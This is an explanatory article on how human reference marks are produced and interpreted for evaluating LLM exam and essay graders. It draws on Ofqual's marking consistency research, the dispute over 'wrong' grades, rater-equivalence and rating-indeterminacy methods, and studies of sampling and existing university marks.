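# How expert reference marks for testing LLM grading are made, and what makes them trustworthy

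## What are reference marks, and what are they used for?

A reference mark is a mark that human experts give to a piece of student work so that others can compare a computer's mark with it. The computer's mark comes from a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Exam boards, universities and software firms are trying out LLMs for marking exam answers and essays, and before relying on one they need to know how close its marks are to those of competent people. A marker is a person who marks answers (the research literature also uses rater, grader, examiner and annotator), and an LLM grader is an LLM used for the same job.

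Two experts who mark the same essay often disagree, so a reference mark depends on which experts somebody chooses, what rules they are given, and how their two or three different marks are turned into one. Machine-learning researchers often call the human marks "ground truth", which is too strong a term for marks that depend on these decisions.

### What an LLM grader receives and returns

In the simplest arrangement, an LLM grader receives the question, the student's answer and the rubric, the written rules for awarding marks (British exam boards call it a mark scheme). It returns a mark, usually with a few sentences of justification. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, Williamson (2026) points out that this arrangement involves no training on human-marked answers. Expert judgement enters only through the rubric, the instructions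 around it and sometimes a few exemplars, which are answers with an agreed mark and a reason for it.

Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, argued in 1966 that computers could score essays, and in 1968 he published results from a program called Project Essay Grade. Programs like it measured surface features, such as word count, and used essays already marked by people to work out how much weight to give each feature. A general-purpose model can mark essays without first being given marked ones, but its users still need marked essays to check whether its marks are any good.

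Some questions can be tested without reference marks. If the only creditworthy answer is "oxygen", a programmer can write a rule that gives one mark for the word and zero for anything else, and anyone can read the rule and check it. No such rule works for a six-mark explanation, because someone has to judge whether a loosely worded sentence deserves credit. Looking inside the model does not show whether its mark is right either. Williamson notes that even a model's designers cannot readily explain why an input leads to a particular output, and that the reasons a model gives for a mark may not reflect how it arrived at the mark. The same answer can also receive different marks on different runs, even at the settings meant to minimise randomness. The remaining option is to compare the model's marks with the judgement of people already trusted to mark the exam.

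The comparison tests the model, rubric and instructions together. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave several models physics answers to mark, along with deliberately false solutions. The models' marks moved further from the human marks, which suggests that the models relied on whatever solution they received. A good result with one rubric is therefore weak evidence that the same model will mark well with another.

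### One answer, from exam script to comparison

Suppose 20,000 pupils have sat a biology paper, and the exam board wants to know how well an LLM would mark it. One six-mark question describes a pupil who moves a lamp towards a piece of pondweed and counts the bubbles coming off it. The bubbles come faster as the lamp gets closer, and then the rate levels off. The question asks pupils to explain these results.

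Careful re-marking of 20,000 answers would cost too much, so the board's staff choose a few hundred. They look for weak, middling and strong answers, some in textbook phrases and some in the pupil's own words. One of those they choose reads:

> When the lamp is close the plant gets more light so it photosynthesises faster and makes more oxygen, thats the bubbles. Then it stops going up because it has all the light it can use. It would need more of something else like carbon dioxide.

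The staff remove the pupil's name and any mark the answer has already had. They also type out the answer without correcting its missing apostrophe. Williamson notes that most scripts in England's regulated exams are handwritten. If the staff made a transcription error, the model would mark something the pupil did not write.

The rubric gives one mark for each of six points:

1. Moving the lamp closer gives the plant more light.
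2. More light speeds up photosynthesis.
3. The bubbles are oxygen, which photosynthesis produces.
4. Where the rate levels off, light is no longer the limiting factor.
5. Another factor, such as carbon dioxide or temperature, now limits the rate.
6. The answer gives a reason why that factor matters, for example that photosynthesis uses up carbon dioxide.

Two biology teachers who have practised on exemplars now mark the answer without seeing each other's marks, which is called blind double marking. Marker A gives 3 because the pupil makes the first three points but never mentions a limiting factor, and "something else like carbon dioxide" looks like a guess. Marker B gives 5, accepting the last two sentences as points 4 and 5 in everyday language and withholding only point 6. The gap may be specific to this answer, or it may come from severity, a marker's steady tendency to mark lower or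 higher than others. The board can tell which only by looking at many answers.

Adjudication is the procedure for turning the two marks into one. This board sends any answer whose two marks differ by more than one to a senior examiner. The senior examiner decides that the question tests understanding of limiting factors and not the term itself, allows points 4 and 5, and agrees with both markers that point 6 is missing, so the reference mark is 5. The senior examiner also writes down the reason and adds the pupil's phrasing to the rubric as acceptable. The markers then have to go back to earlier answers in which they refused credit for similar words.

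The LLM grader, given the same question, rubric and typed answer, returns 4, which is one mark too harsh against the reference mark of 5. If the board had averaged its two markers' marks, the reference mark would have been 4 and the model exactly right. If it had used only Marker A's mark, the reference mark would have been 3 and the model one mark too generous. A senior examiner's ruling produces a definitive mark, while an average estimates the true score, which is the mean mark that all qualified markers would give.

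One answer is weak evidence, so the board repeats the comparison for all the chosen answers and summarises the differences in an agreement statistic. This is often quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Real reference marks depend on similar decisions. Yeadon and colleagues at Durham University took 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions, all written by an older language model, GPT-3.5, and had three people mark each one. All three agreed on 76.7% of the answers. On another 20.5% two of the three agreed, and the majority mark became the reference. On the remaining 32 answers all three marks differed, and the researchers used the rounded average. Disagreement on nearly a quarter of the answers is a lot, given that most of the questions carried only one or two marks. The markers worked from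 a reference answer without the official mark schemes, because the models would not have them either. This makes the comparison fair, but the reference marks may differ from those an exam board would have awarded. For a further 771 university exam answers, some from GPT-3.5 and some from GPT-4, the reference was the mark given by the academic who had set the question. Using one marker takes less work but doesn't show how often a second expert would have disagreed.

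### Adjusting a grader, testing it and monitoring it

Human marks do three jobs, and much confusion comes from using one set of marks for more than one of them.

A developer may use reference marks to adjust a grader. Older systems were trained on them, and some developers still fine-tune a language model by training it further on marked answers. With a general-purpose model, the adjustments are often smaller. The developer may try different wordings of the instructions, choose which exemplars to include, or add a mark to every score because the model marks too low.

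Human marks are also used to test a grader once its developer has stopped changing it. The result applies to the kinds of question and student in the test, and may not carry over to others. Yeadon and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models on several kinds of physics work. They measured how closely each model's ranking of the answers matched the human markers' ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The figure was above 0.6 for structured questions and above 0.83 for scientific plots. For 55 scripts of short essays it stayed near zero, even after exemplars had brought the models' average mark close to the human average. Inconsistent human marking may explain part of this result, since no model can agree closely with markers who disagree with each other. All five models now have successors, and these figures are a poor guide to how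 the newer models would do.

Williamson observes that a developer who offers no evidence beyond agreement with human marks has shown only that the grader predicts those marks. The grader may do this in a quite different way from how people mark, for instance by rewarding length. Agreement also cannot show that a grader marks better than people do, because any difference from the human mark counts as an error.

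The third use of reference marks is to monitor a grader in service. A grader that passed its test in March may behave differently in June, because providers sometimes update their models without telling users, and because syllabuses, questions and students change. Exam boards already monitor human markers by adding seeds, which are answers with a definitive mark, unannounced to each marker's pile. A board could give seeds to an LLM grader in the same way, or have people mark a sample of live answers alongside it. Those people should not see the model's mark first. Williamson warns that reviewers who start from a machine's mark may anchor on it or approve it with little scrutiny. Their marks would then no longer be an independent check.

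### Why the answers used for adjusting stay out of the test

Suppose the developer puts the pondweed answer and its mark of 5 into the instructions as an exemplar, then includes the same answer in the test. If the model returns 5, it may only have copied the mark, so the result doesn't show how it would mark another pupil who explains limiting factors in their own words.

A less obvious danger is that choosing the best-scoring instructions makes the grader look more accurate than it is. Suppose a developer tries twenty wordings of the instructions on 100 marked answers, and each wording would match the reference mark on 70% of answers in the long run. On any particular 100 answers, chance will typically move that figure up or down by four or five percentage points. If the twenty results varied independently, the best would come out at about 78% by luck alone. In practice the gain from luck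 is smaller, because every wording is tested on the same answers and the results overlap. But on 100 fresh answers, the winning wording would still tend to fall back to 70%.

The remedy is to divide the marked answers before any adjusting starts and keep the test portion unused until the end. Williamson cites guidance from ETS, the American testing organisation, that calls for building and evaluating scoring models on independent samples. Answers published with their marks carry a further risk, because a general-purpose model may have seen them in its original training, and outsiders cannot fully establish what text that training included.

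Testing a grader on fresh answers to old questions may still not be enough. Schneider and colleagues, whose work Williamson discusses, found reason to expect accuracy to vary considerably between questions, and they recommend checking an automated grader on every new exam. They concede that the extra human marking takes away much of the saving. The problem is acute in England, where exam boards write new papers for each session and almost never test the questions beforehand. A new question has no marked answers until students have sat the paper, and by then the results are due within weeks.

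### What the rules allow

The stakes are large because some 240 awarding organisations, the bodies that set and mark regulated qualifications, issue about 11 million certificates a year, according to Ofqual's policy paper on AI (2024). In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all of them to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Its regulations require a human judgement in marking decisions, and it feared unfairness from bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how marks are decided. Better evidence from reference marks could address some of these fears, but it could not by itself meet the requirement for human judgement. That requirement is partly a matter of definition, since Ofqual defines an assessor as a person, as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains to schools and colleges.

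The rule still stands. Ofqual issued a new version of the policy on 16 July 2026, but said in its notice, which the teachers' association BATOD reposted as *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, that "our regulatory approach remains the same". RM, an exam technology company that is adding AI marking to its platform alongside human markers, reports in *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to permit. In the European Union, as Yeadon and colleagues note, AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes fall into the "high-risk" category of the AI Act. The Act permits such systems on conditions that include human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy.

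Ofqual does encourage using AI to check human marking. A model and a human marker each mark the same answer, and if their marks differ widely, the answer goes to another examiner. The exam board needs reference marks for this too, because it has to know how often the model is right when the two disagree.

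## Is there such a thing as the correct mark?

An exam board cannot measure how often a model marks correctly until it has decided what makes a mark correct. For an essay, the correct mark might be the one a senior examiner sets, the average of what all qualified markers would give, or the one a group agrees on after discussion. There might also be no single correct mark, only a range that competent people could defend.

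### One essay, four references

Suppose a pupil writes a history essay, worth up to 20 marks, on why the Weimar Republic collapsed. The rubric gives 9 to 12 marks for explaining several causes clearly, and 13 to 16 for also weighing them against each other. The pupil explains four causes well but weighs them only in the last paragraph. Of 100 qualified markers who each mark the essay independently, ten give it 11, 35 give it 12, 30 give it 13, 20 give it 14 and five give it 15.

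The principal examiner, who is in charge of the paper, gives it 14 because the rubric doesn't say where in the essay the weighing has to come. That is the definitive mark, and it rests on the examiner's authority. If the examiner's decision is like a referee's, it is correct because the examiner made it, however many markers disagree, but if it is an expert's best estimate, it can be mistaken. Ofqual's researchers Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) lean towards the second view in *Marking consistency metrics*. They accept that a definitive mark may be wrong when the markers' most common mark is different. They also found that boards keep no formal record of who decided each definitive mark.

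The true score can be written T = E[H | answer], where H is a randomly chosen marker's mark and E is the average. Here T is 12.75. A board doesn't have 100 markers for one essay, so it has to estimate T from a few. With marks as scattered as these, the average of two marks would typically miss T by about 0.7 of a mark, and the average of four by about 0.5. The true score also depends on who counts as qualified, and it reflects markers' slips as well as their judgements. If the ten people who gave 11 had all overlooked the last page, the average without them would be 12.9. The true score can also be a mark that nobody would defend. If half the markers give an essay 6 for missing the point of the question and the other half give it 16, its true score is 11.

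Suppose three markers first give 12, 12 and 14, then discuss the work and agree on a consensus mark of 13. This is an improvement if the discussion brought out something that one of them had missed. If two of them simply deferred to a more senior colleague, the result is closer to a definitive mark. Another three markers might have agreed on 12.

The legitimate range for this essay might run from 12 to 14, since the rubric doesn't say how much weighing is enough for the higher band. Someone still has to decide where the range ends, and can't just use the lowest and highest marks given, because those may be mistakes.

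Now suppose that two LLM graders mark the essay. Grader A returns 12 and Grader B returns 14.

| Reference | Value | Grader A (12) | Grader B (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive mark | 14 | 2 too low | exact |
| True score | 12.75 | 0.75 too low | 1.25 too high |
| Consensus | 13 | 1 too low | 1 too high |
| Legitimate range | 12 to 14 | acceptable | acceptable |

Grader B is better by the definitive mark and Grader A by the true score. Over many essays such differences could cancel out, but they won't if the senior examiner consistently values something that most markers do not.

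### How often do candidates get the definitive grade?

England has unusually good data on how much ordinary markers' marks differ from definitive marks. Its exam boards use seeds to check their markers, and they record both the marker's mark and the definitive mark for each seed. Ofqual has used these records to estimate the probability that a candidate receives the definitive grade, which is the grade they would get if every answer received its definitive mark. It calls these estimates marking consistency metrics.

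For each question, the researchers subtract the definitive mark from the ordinary marker's mark, then work out the average difference and its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Different people usually mark different questions on the same script, so the researchers treat the differences as independent and add up the averages and the variances (squared standard deviations) to get the likely error on a whole paper. They assume that this error follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and work out how often it would move a candidate across a grade boundary.

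Suppose marks from 50 to 59 earn a B, and markers' totals scatter around the definitive total with a standard deviation of 4 and no overall bias. A candidate whose definitive total is 55 has a 79% chance of getting the B. A candidate on 50 has only a 54% chance, because losing one mark turns the B into a C. If the B ran from 50 to 69 instead, the same markers would give a candidate in the middle of the grade a B 99% of the time. The metric therefore depends on the width of the grades as well as the marking. The published figure is the average of these chances, weighted by how many candidates fall on each mark.

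The 2016 report covered single exam papers. Dickens read the figures off its chart for the newspaper Schools Week, in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given ‘correct’ grade, Ofqual finds*. The probability of receiving the definitive grade was just over 50% in English literature, about 62% in history, and more than 85% in physics, French and Spanish.

Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira's update of *Marking consistency metrics* (2018), which draws on 16.4 million marks from the 2017 exams, also gives figures for whole qualifications. These matter more to pupils, who receive one grade for all their papers in a subject.

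| Subject | Definitive grade on one paper | Definitive grade in the whole qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88% | 96% |
| Economics | 58% | 74% |
| History | 51% | 56% |
| English literature | 51% | 55 to 60% |
| English language and literature | 45% | 52% |

Grades for whole qualifications are more reliable than grades for single papers because errors partly cancel across papers. With two papers like the one in the example, the grade becomes 20 marks wide, but the standard deviation grows only from 4 to 5.7. A mid-grade candidate's chance of receiving the definitive grade therefore rises from 79% to 92%. In every qualification, the probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 95%.

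The single-paper figure for history is lower in the second report than in the first, but this is not evidence that marking got worse, because the first report used simulated candidates, the second used real mark distributions, and many of the qualifications had changed in between. Rhead and colleagues found that agreement with the definitive mark was stable from 2013 to 2017 on six-mark questions in seven subjects, including history.

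All these figures depend on the seeds being about as hard to mark as ordinary answers. Marking looks more consistent than it is if boards choose easy seeds, and less consistent if they choose awkward ones to test their markers.

### Are the other grades wrong?

Dennis Sherwood, a consultant who became the best-known critic of these results, weighted the 2018 figures by the number of candidates in each subject and got an average of about 75%. In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, he estimated that about 200,000 A-level grades (for exams taken at 18) and more than 1.3 million GCSE grades (for exams taken at 16) were wrong in one summer.

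In its *Response to Sunday Times story about A level grades* (2019), Ofqual rejected the word "wrong", denied that every answer has a single right mark, and said that more than one grade could legitimately reflect a student's performance. Beth Black, then its director of research, had given an example earlier that year in *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don’t …yet* (2019). An essay may sit on the cusp between "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge", and if some examiners give it 7 and others 8, it is hard to call either mark an error. Black adds that this does not make every mark legitimate.

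The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Sherwood does not think marking is sloppy, and accepts that a script given 54 could legitimately have received 53 or 55. Sherwood's complaint is that when a grade boundary falls within that range, the grade depends on who happened to mark the script.

Sherwood's article describes the study behind the 75% figure as if senior examiners had re-marked whole scripts. An experienced examiner pointed out in the comments below it that the data came from seeds, so the 75% is the output of a model built up from single questions. Sherwood also treats the figure as the chance that two different examiners would award the same grade. Two ordinary markers would usually agree less often than that, since both of their marks can differ from the definitive one. The figure supports the claim that about one grade in four would change if definitive marks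 replaced ordinary ones. Calling all of those grades wrong assumes that the definitive mark is the only correct one, a view Ofqual gave some encouragement to when its 2016 report used "true" as another word for "definitive".

Ofqual's reply has a gap of its own. At a meeting described in the Education Policy Institute's *Round-table discussion* (2018), Ofqual listed four causes of differences in marks:

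- procedural error, such as failing to mark every page
- attentional error, when an examiner's concentration lapses
- inferential uncertainty, when the candidate has not written enough to settle the matter
- definitional uncertainty, when the mark scheme itself allows a range of marks

A mark given because the examiner missed a page is wrong by any standard, but a mark within the range the scheme allows is not. The metrics do not distinguish among the four. Rhead and colleagues expect that the probabilities would be "somewhat higher" if they could count every legitimate mark, but boards record only one per seed, so nobody knows how much higher. The data do not show whether the missing quarter of grades are legitimate or wrong.

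Exam boards can check markers against a definitive mark without treating every other mark as a mistake. They already allow a tolerance around the definitive mark, and a marker who stays within it can carry on marking. Another objection, from the teachers' magazine Tes, therefore seems too harsh. *Need to know* (2018) suggests that sceptics might think Ofqual measures consistency against definitive marks and then disowns them when the results look bad.

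In *How reliable are exam grades?*, Mary Curnock Cook, a former director at the government's curriculum authority, defends the grades on different grounds. Boards changed only 9,910 of 846,885 AS and A level grades in a year, just over 1%, and Curnock Cook argues that schools would challenge far more grades if a quarter were wrong. But schools challenge only a small share of grades, and Ofqual tells boards not to replace one legitimate mark with another on review. That rule would keep the rate of changes low even if a second marker would often have given a different grade.

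Ofqual's reason for the rule is fairness. Its research had found that reviewers who knew a student was close to a boundary tended to look for extra marks. Ofqual's *How do we achieve fairness in exams* (2019) explains that this was unfair to students who had not asked for a review. That is a good reason not to give a second opinion only to those who ask, but it doesn't remove the unfairness in the original mark. In a comment on Curnock Cook's article, Sherwood imagines a GCSE English script that could legitimately receive 35, 36 or 37 marks, with the boundary for a grade 4 at 36. A pupil unlucky enough to be given 35 gets a grade 3 and has to resit. The argument was still going on in 2026, when The Observer, in the headline of *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English*, blamed the resits on who had marked the papers.

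On balance, Ofqual is right that a grade can differ from the definitive one without being a mistake, and Sherwood is right that this is little comfort to a pupil on a grade boundary. For testing LLM graders, the figures are more useful than their disagreement. A model that gave the definitive grade to 55% of candidates would do about as well as human markers in English literature, but far worse than them in mathematics.

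### How many markers is a model worth?

If human performance is the standard, we can compare the model with people directly. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proposes doing this with rater equivalence, the smallest number of human markers whose combined judgement matches the model's performance.

To calculate a model's rater equivalence, a researcher needs several independent marks for each answer. The researcher sets one marker's mark aside and measures how well the model predicts it, then does the same with one other marker, with two markers combined, and so on. Repeating this with different markers set aside gives an average score for the model and for each size of panel. A graph of score against panel size is called a power curve, and the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's score is the model's rater equivalence. In Resnick and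 colleagues' example, the model scores slightly below a two-person panel, and its rater equivalence is 1.96. Testing a panel of two takes at least three marks per answer, because the mark being predicted must come from someone outside the panel.

Most researchers compare a model with the majority vote, but this hides the difference between a close call and an obvious one, which comparing it with one marker at a time reveals. Suppose 60% of markers would pass an essay and the model passes it. The model agrees with 60% of individual markers, but it would score 100% against the majority vote of a very large panel, the same as on an essay that everybody would pass. Resnick and colleagues prove that, where differing judgements are all valid, averaging the scores against individual markers gives an unbiased estimate of how well the model serves the people concerned, and that scoring against a majority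 vote can even put two models in the wrong order. They also recommend scoring against individual markers where a correct answer exists but errors on obvious cases do more harm than errors on borderline ones. They show that if a correct answer exists but nobody can observe it, and all errors are equally bad, no size of panel is guaranteed to give the right verdict.

The calculation is simple for numerical marks. Suppose markers' marks scatter around the true score with variance σ², and the model's marks have a mean squared error of e². The average of k markers has a mean squared error of σ²/k, so the model is as accurate as the average of k = σ²/e² markers. When the model and the panel are both used to predict another marker's mark, that marker's own scatter adds the same amount to both errors, so k doesn't change. If markers typically miss the true score by 1 mark and the model by 0.7, the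 model is as accurate as the average of about two markers. Halving the model's error would raise that to about eight.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to name a correct mark for any answer, but it still requires a choice between ideas of correctness. If predictions are judged by squared error, the best one for the Weimar essay is the true score, 12.75, whereas if only exact matches count, the best is 12, the most common mark. The choice of markers matters too. Resnick and colleagues mention a course in which a panel of students' peers is measured against the professor's marks, which makes the professor's judgement the standard again. And because the unit of measurement is a human marker, being worth two markers is a modest achievement when the markers are erratic.

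### When the rubric permits several marks

A marker who thinks an essay deserves either 12 or 13 still has to enter one number. Recent research on LLMs that judge other AI systems' output studies this problem under the name rating indeterminacy, which means that more than one rating can be correct because the instructions are ambiguous or because people disagree for good reasons. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forced choice, where a person picks one rating, from a response set, where the person selects every reasonable rating.

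Requiring markers to choose a single mark can hide whether they would have accepted another. Suppose eight of ten markers give an answer 7 and two give it 8. All ten might have accepted either mark, or each might have been sure that only their own was right. The recorded marks would be the same, but if a model gave the answer 8, all ten markers would accept its mark in the first case and only two would in the second.

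Guerdan and colleagues describe a recorded rating as the result of three things: the set of ratings a person would endorse after careful thought, lapses of attention, and how the person chooses when they have to pick one rating from that set. Models may make that choice differently from people. A model that tends to round down when in doubt will seem to disagree with markers who round up, even if both would accept the same marks.

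To see how much this matters, they had five commercial LLMs rate comments for toxicity. The model that looked best under the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for indeterminacy. Rating toxicity is very different from marking exams, and the figure is unlikely to carry over to essays marked by trained markers with a detailed rubric. But the same problem can arise wherever a mark scheme leaves room for judgement, as Ofqual's category of definitional uncertainty implies.

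A board could adopt the idea by asking some of its markers to record the mark they award and the lowest and highest marks they would defend. This would supply the information missing from the dispute over grades. It would take more of the markers' time, and cautious markers might give wide ranges, which would make almost any model look good. So the board would have to report how wide the ranges were alongside the share of the model's marks that fell inside them.

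### Saying what the reference mark stands for

The right reference depends on what the model is for. If a board wants a model to apply the same standard as its trained markers, definitive marks are the natural choice, provided the board also reports how often ordinary markers match them. If the model is meant to predict what markers in general would award, the reference should be an estimate of the true score, which requires at least two independent marks on some of the answers. A statistic called PRMSE can then allow for the error in those marks. Consensus marks suit a new rubric that experts are still learning to interpret. A legitimate range is more useful for a model that checks human marking, because querying a mark that an examiner could defend wastes a second examiner's time.

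A report on a test should therefore state which kind of mark the reference is meant to be and who decided it, rather than just calling it "expert marks" or "ground truth". The researchers should also keep each marker's original mark so that others can repeat the comparison with a different reference. If a board announced only that Grader B had matched the expert mark on the Weimar essay, readers would not know that three-quarters of qualified markers would have given the essay a lower mark.

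## Which answers should be marked, and can existing marks be used?

A test of an LLM grader uses a few hundred answers to draw conclusions about thousands of others. Whether those conclusions hold depends on how the answers were chosen, and on whether experts marked them for the test or earlier for another purpose.

### Random, proportional and deliberate samples

In a random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection, so the grader's rate of agreement on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its rate on the whole cohort, and a statistician can calculate the estimate's likely error. But a random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 2% of the 20,000 pondweed answers deserve full marks, a random sample of 300 will contain about six, which is too few to show how the grader marks excellent work.

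In a proportional sample, each mark has the same share as in the full pool of answers. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of sample in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* to test different ways of writing a grader's instructions. Evidence-centred design asks test designers to spell out what they want to claim about a student and what in the student's work would support the claim. The answers were stories by American pupils in grades 6, 7 and 8, marked from 0 to 4. The researchers sampled 500 answers per grade from pools of 3,774, 6,532 and 4,643. With the best instructions, the model (GPT-OSS-120B) gave exactly the human mark to between 60% and 79% of answers, depending on the school grade. These figures are fair estimates for the pools too, because the samples have the same mix of marks.

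However, an overall figure can hide poor performance on some kinds of answer. With the worst instructions, the model gave 59% of the answers a 2, while the human markers gave only 20% that mark. A grader like this does well on a cohort of mostly middling answers and badly on one with many excellent and poor ones.

Researchers who want to test how a grader handles answers with rare marks have to include more of them than a random sample would contain. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, choosing 50 first-year bioscience essays from 450 by looking for low, medium and high marks within each ten-mark band. They still could not find enough essays for the ends of the scale, because few in the pool had marks below 50 or above 80.

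Results from a deliberate sample need to be weighted before they can estimate a grader's agreement rate for the whole cohort. Suppose 10% of the pondweed answers are weak, 80% middling and 10% strong, and a grader matches the reference mark on 80% of the middling answers but half of the others. It agrees with the reference on 74% of the whole cohort, but on about 60% of a sample with 100 answers of each kind. The board can bring the estimate back to 74% by weighting each group's result by its share of the cohort. The table gives the typical sampling error of each design in this example, in percentage points.

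| Sample of 300 answers | Weak / middling / strong | Error for the whole cohort | Error for strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 30 / 240 / 30 | 2.5 | about 9 |
| Proportional | exactly 30 / 240 / 30 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Deliberate, then weighted | 100 / 100 / 100 | 3.3 | 5 |

The deliberate sample is slightly less precise for the cohort but much more precise for the strong answers. The proportional sample is barely more precise than the random one, and its main use is to rule out an unlucky draw. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) had such a draw when it split 761 university essays at random, a fifth for adjusting the graders and the rest for testing them. All five third-class essays from Cambridge (marks in the 40s) landed in the test portion, leaving none for adjusting the graders. The chance of that was nearly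 one in three.

Weighting corrects a rate of agreement, but correlations and QWK need more care because they depend on how widely the marks are spread. Suppose a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 6 marks out of 100 and are unrelated to essay quality. If the reference marks have a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between the grader's marks and the reference marks is 0.86. It falls to 0.64 if the reference marks have a standard deviation of 5, even though the grader is just as accurate. A sample with extra essays from both ends of the scale therefore makes a grader look better on these statistics than an ordinary cohort would.

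Some answers are odd in ways that have little to do with their mark. A pupil may copy out the question, write on the wrong topic, make a correct argument that the rubric's author did not foresee, or ask the grader for a high mark. Staff have to search for such answers or write some themselves. They should report results on these answers separately, since nobody knows how common they will be in future exams.

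Choosing answers by mark requires an initial mark. A board can use a quick first mark for this, as long as the people who produce the reference marks do not see it.

### Which students and which questions?

A sample can match the cohort's marks without being representative of its students. Australia's curriculum and assessment authority took unusual care over this when it tested a pre-LLM automated marking system on NAPLAN, the national literacy and numeracy tests. Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz, in *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, describe three studies, the first of which used 6,466 pieces of writing from 2015. To stratify the sample, they grouped schools by state or territory, type and remoteness, and drew from each group. They also made sure that some pupils typed on laptops and others on tablets. In each of the four year groups, the average score of the chosen schools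 was within six points of the national average, on a scale where the national averages ran from 416 to 546.

The sample still has limits. Lazendic and colleagues left out very remote schools for logistical reasons, so their results do not cover pupils there. School authorities nominated some of the schools, so the sample was not fully random. The Year 9 pupils came from only 18 schools, and pupils who share teachers tend to write alike, so their 1,353 scripts carry less information than the same number from more schools would.

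The researchers also widened the range of marks by giving some of the younger pupils' tasks to Year 7 and some of the older pupils' tasks to Year 5. Top marks were still scarce. On one task, the automated system never gave the top mark for several criteria. Lazendic and colleagues think this was most likely because the human markers had given too few top marks for it to learn from.

Two groups of experienced markers scored every script independently, and a team of marking leaders gave a third score, which the report calls the "true score" and exam boards would call a definitive mark. Total scores typically correlated at 0.86 between the two groups of markers and at 0.85 between the system and the markers. The markers were less typical than the pupils, because all of them were experienced, whereas up to 30% of markers in a live NAPLAN session are novices. The system therefore probably matched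 a higher level of human agreement than usual.

Questions need to be sampled as well as answers. Xiong and colleagues used one writing task per grade, and the NAPLAN study had over 1,300 scripts for each of its four tasks. Kay and colleagues' 50 essays answered 21 questions, and Corsi and colleagues' 761 came from 87 assignments, or about nine essays each. Many answers to one question show precisely how well the grader marks that question, but little about how it will mark others. A few answers to each of many questions give a better idea of how the grader will do in general, but they cannot show which questions it marks badly. An exam board that writes new papers every session needs a sample that covers many questions, however many answers it can have marked.

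Consent can also skew a sample. Corsi and colleagues used essays from 125 volunteers, about six each, and warn that the volunteers' marks may differ from those of their full year groups. Kay and colleagues asked students to opt out if they objected, and 422 of the 450 left their essays in.

### What can marks that already exist show?

Universities hold large numbers of essays that staff have already marked, and using those marks costs almost nothing. OpRaise, a Cambridge-led project, used such marks. It first reported in May 2026, in *AI in University Assessment*, and Corsi and colleagues' paper is the full account. Students had submitted the essays for formal assessment in 50 psychology modules at three British universities between 2022 and 2025. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked the same essays.

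The reference was the formal mark each essay had received through normal marking. OpRaise describes these as moderated marks from expert assessors. Moderation usually means a colleague checks a sample of the marks, often while seeing the first marker's mark and comments, so a moderated mark isn't evidence that two people judged the essay independently. Corsi and colleagues had one mark per essay and no independent re-marks.

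The table shows how a weighted average of the three models' marks compared with the human marks on the test essays.

| University | Standard deviation of human marks | Average gap between model and human | Same degree class | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 9.0 | 5.2 marks | 63% | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 7.0 | 5.2 marks | 53% | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 11.2 | 8.3 marks | 35% | 0.34 |

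The average gap is the same at Cambridge and Nottingham, but QWK is much lower at Nottingham, where the marks are bunched more closely together. Manchester Metropolitan has the lowest QWK even though its marks are the most spread out, which should raise QWK. Corsi and colleagues calculated that the mix of grades accounts for only 0.4 of the 3.1-mark difference in average gap between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking. With only one human mark per essay, nobody can tell whether the models marked worse at Manchester Metropolitan or the human marks there were less consistent.

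The researchers had to take their human benchmark from studies of other students' work, published in 1990 and 1997, in which correlations between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model's rank correlation with the human marks at Cambridge was 0.67. That is within the range, but the range is so wide that the result is little evidence of whether the model did as well as a second Cambridge examiner would have.

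Some of the findings do not depend much on the quality of the human marks. The best instructions differed from model to model, and giving the models the university's full rubric made none of them more accurate. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent, so averaging their marks helped little. They also bunched their marks towards the middle. The models gave essays with human marks below 50 about 12 marks more than the humans did, and first-class essays (70 and above) about 12 fewer, although errors in single human marks can produce part of such a pattern. Inconsistent human marks would make the models look worse than they are, so that limitation is not a reason for more caution about using the models, although Corsi and colleagues write that every limitation of their study is.

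Kay and colleagues' reference marks have the same weakness. A single academic had marked each of the 50 essays, on seven criteria that combine into an overall mark. The researchers gave the essays to two versions of ChatGPT, both now superseded, under four sets of conditions. The models' average overall mark ranged from 3.6 below the human average to 7.3 above it, but on individual essays their marks ranged from 24 below the academic's to 21 above. The study had no second academic's marks to help check such large disagreements. Kay and colleagues accept that treating the human marks as reliable is "possibly flawed", and they recommend comparing models with consensus marks instead.

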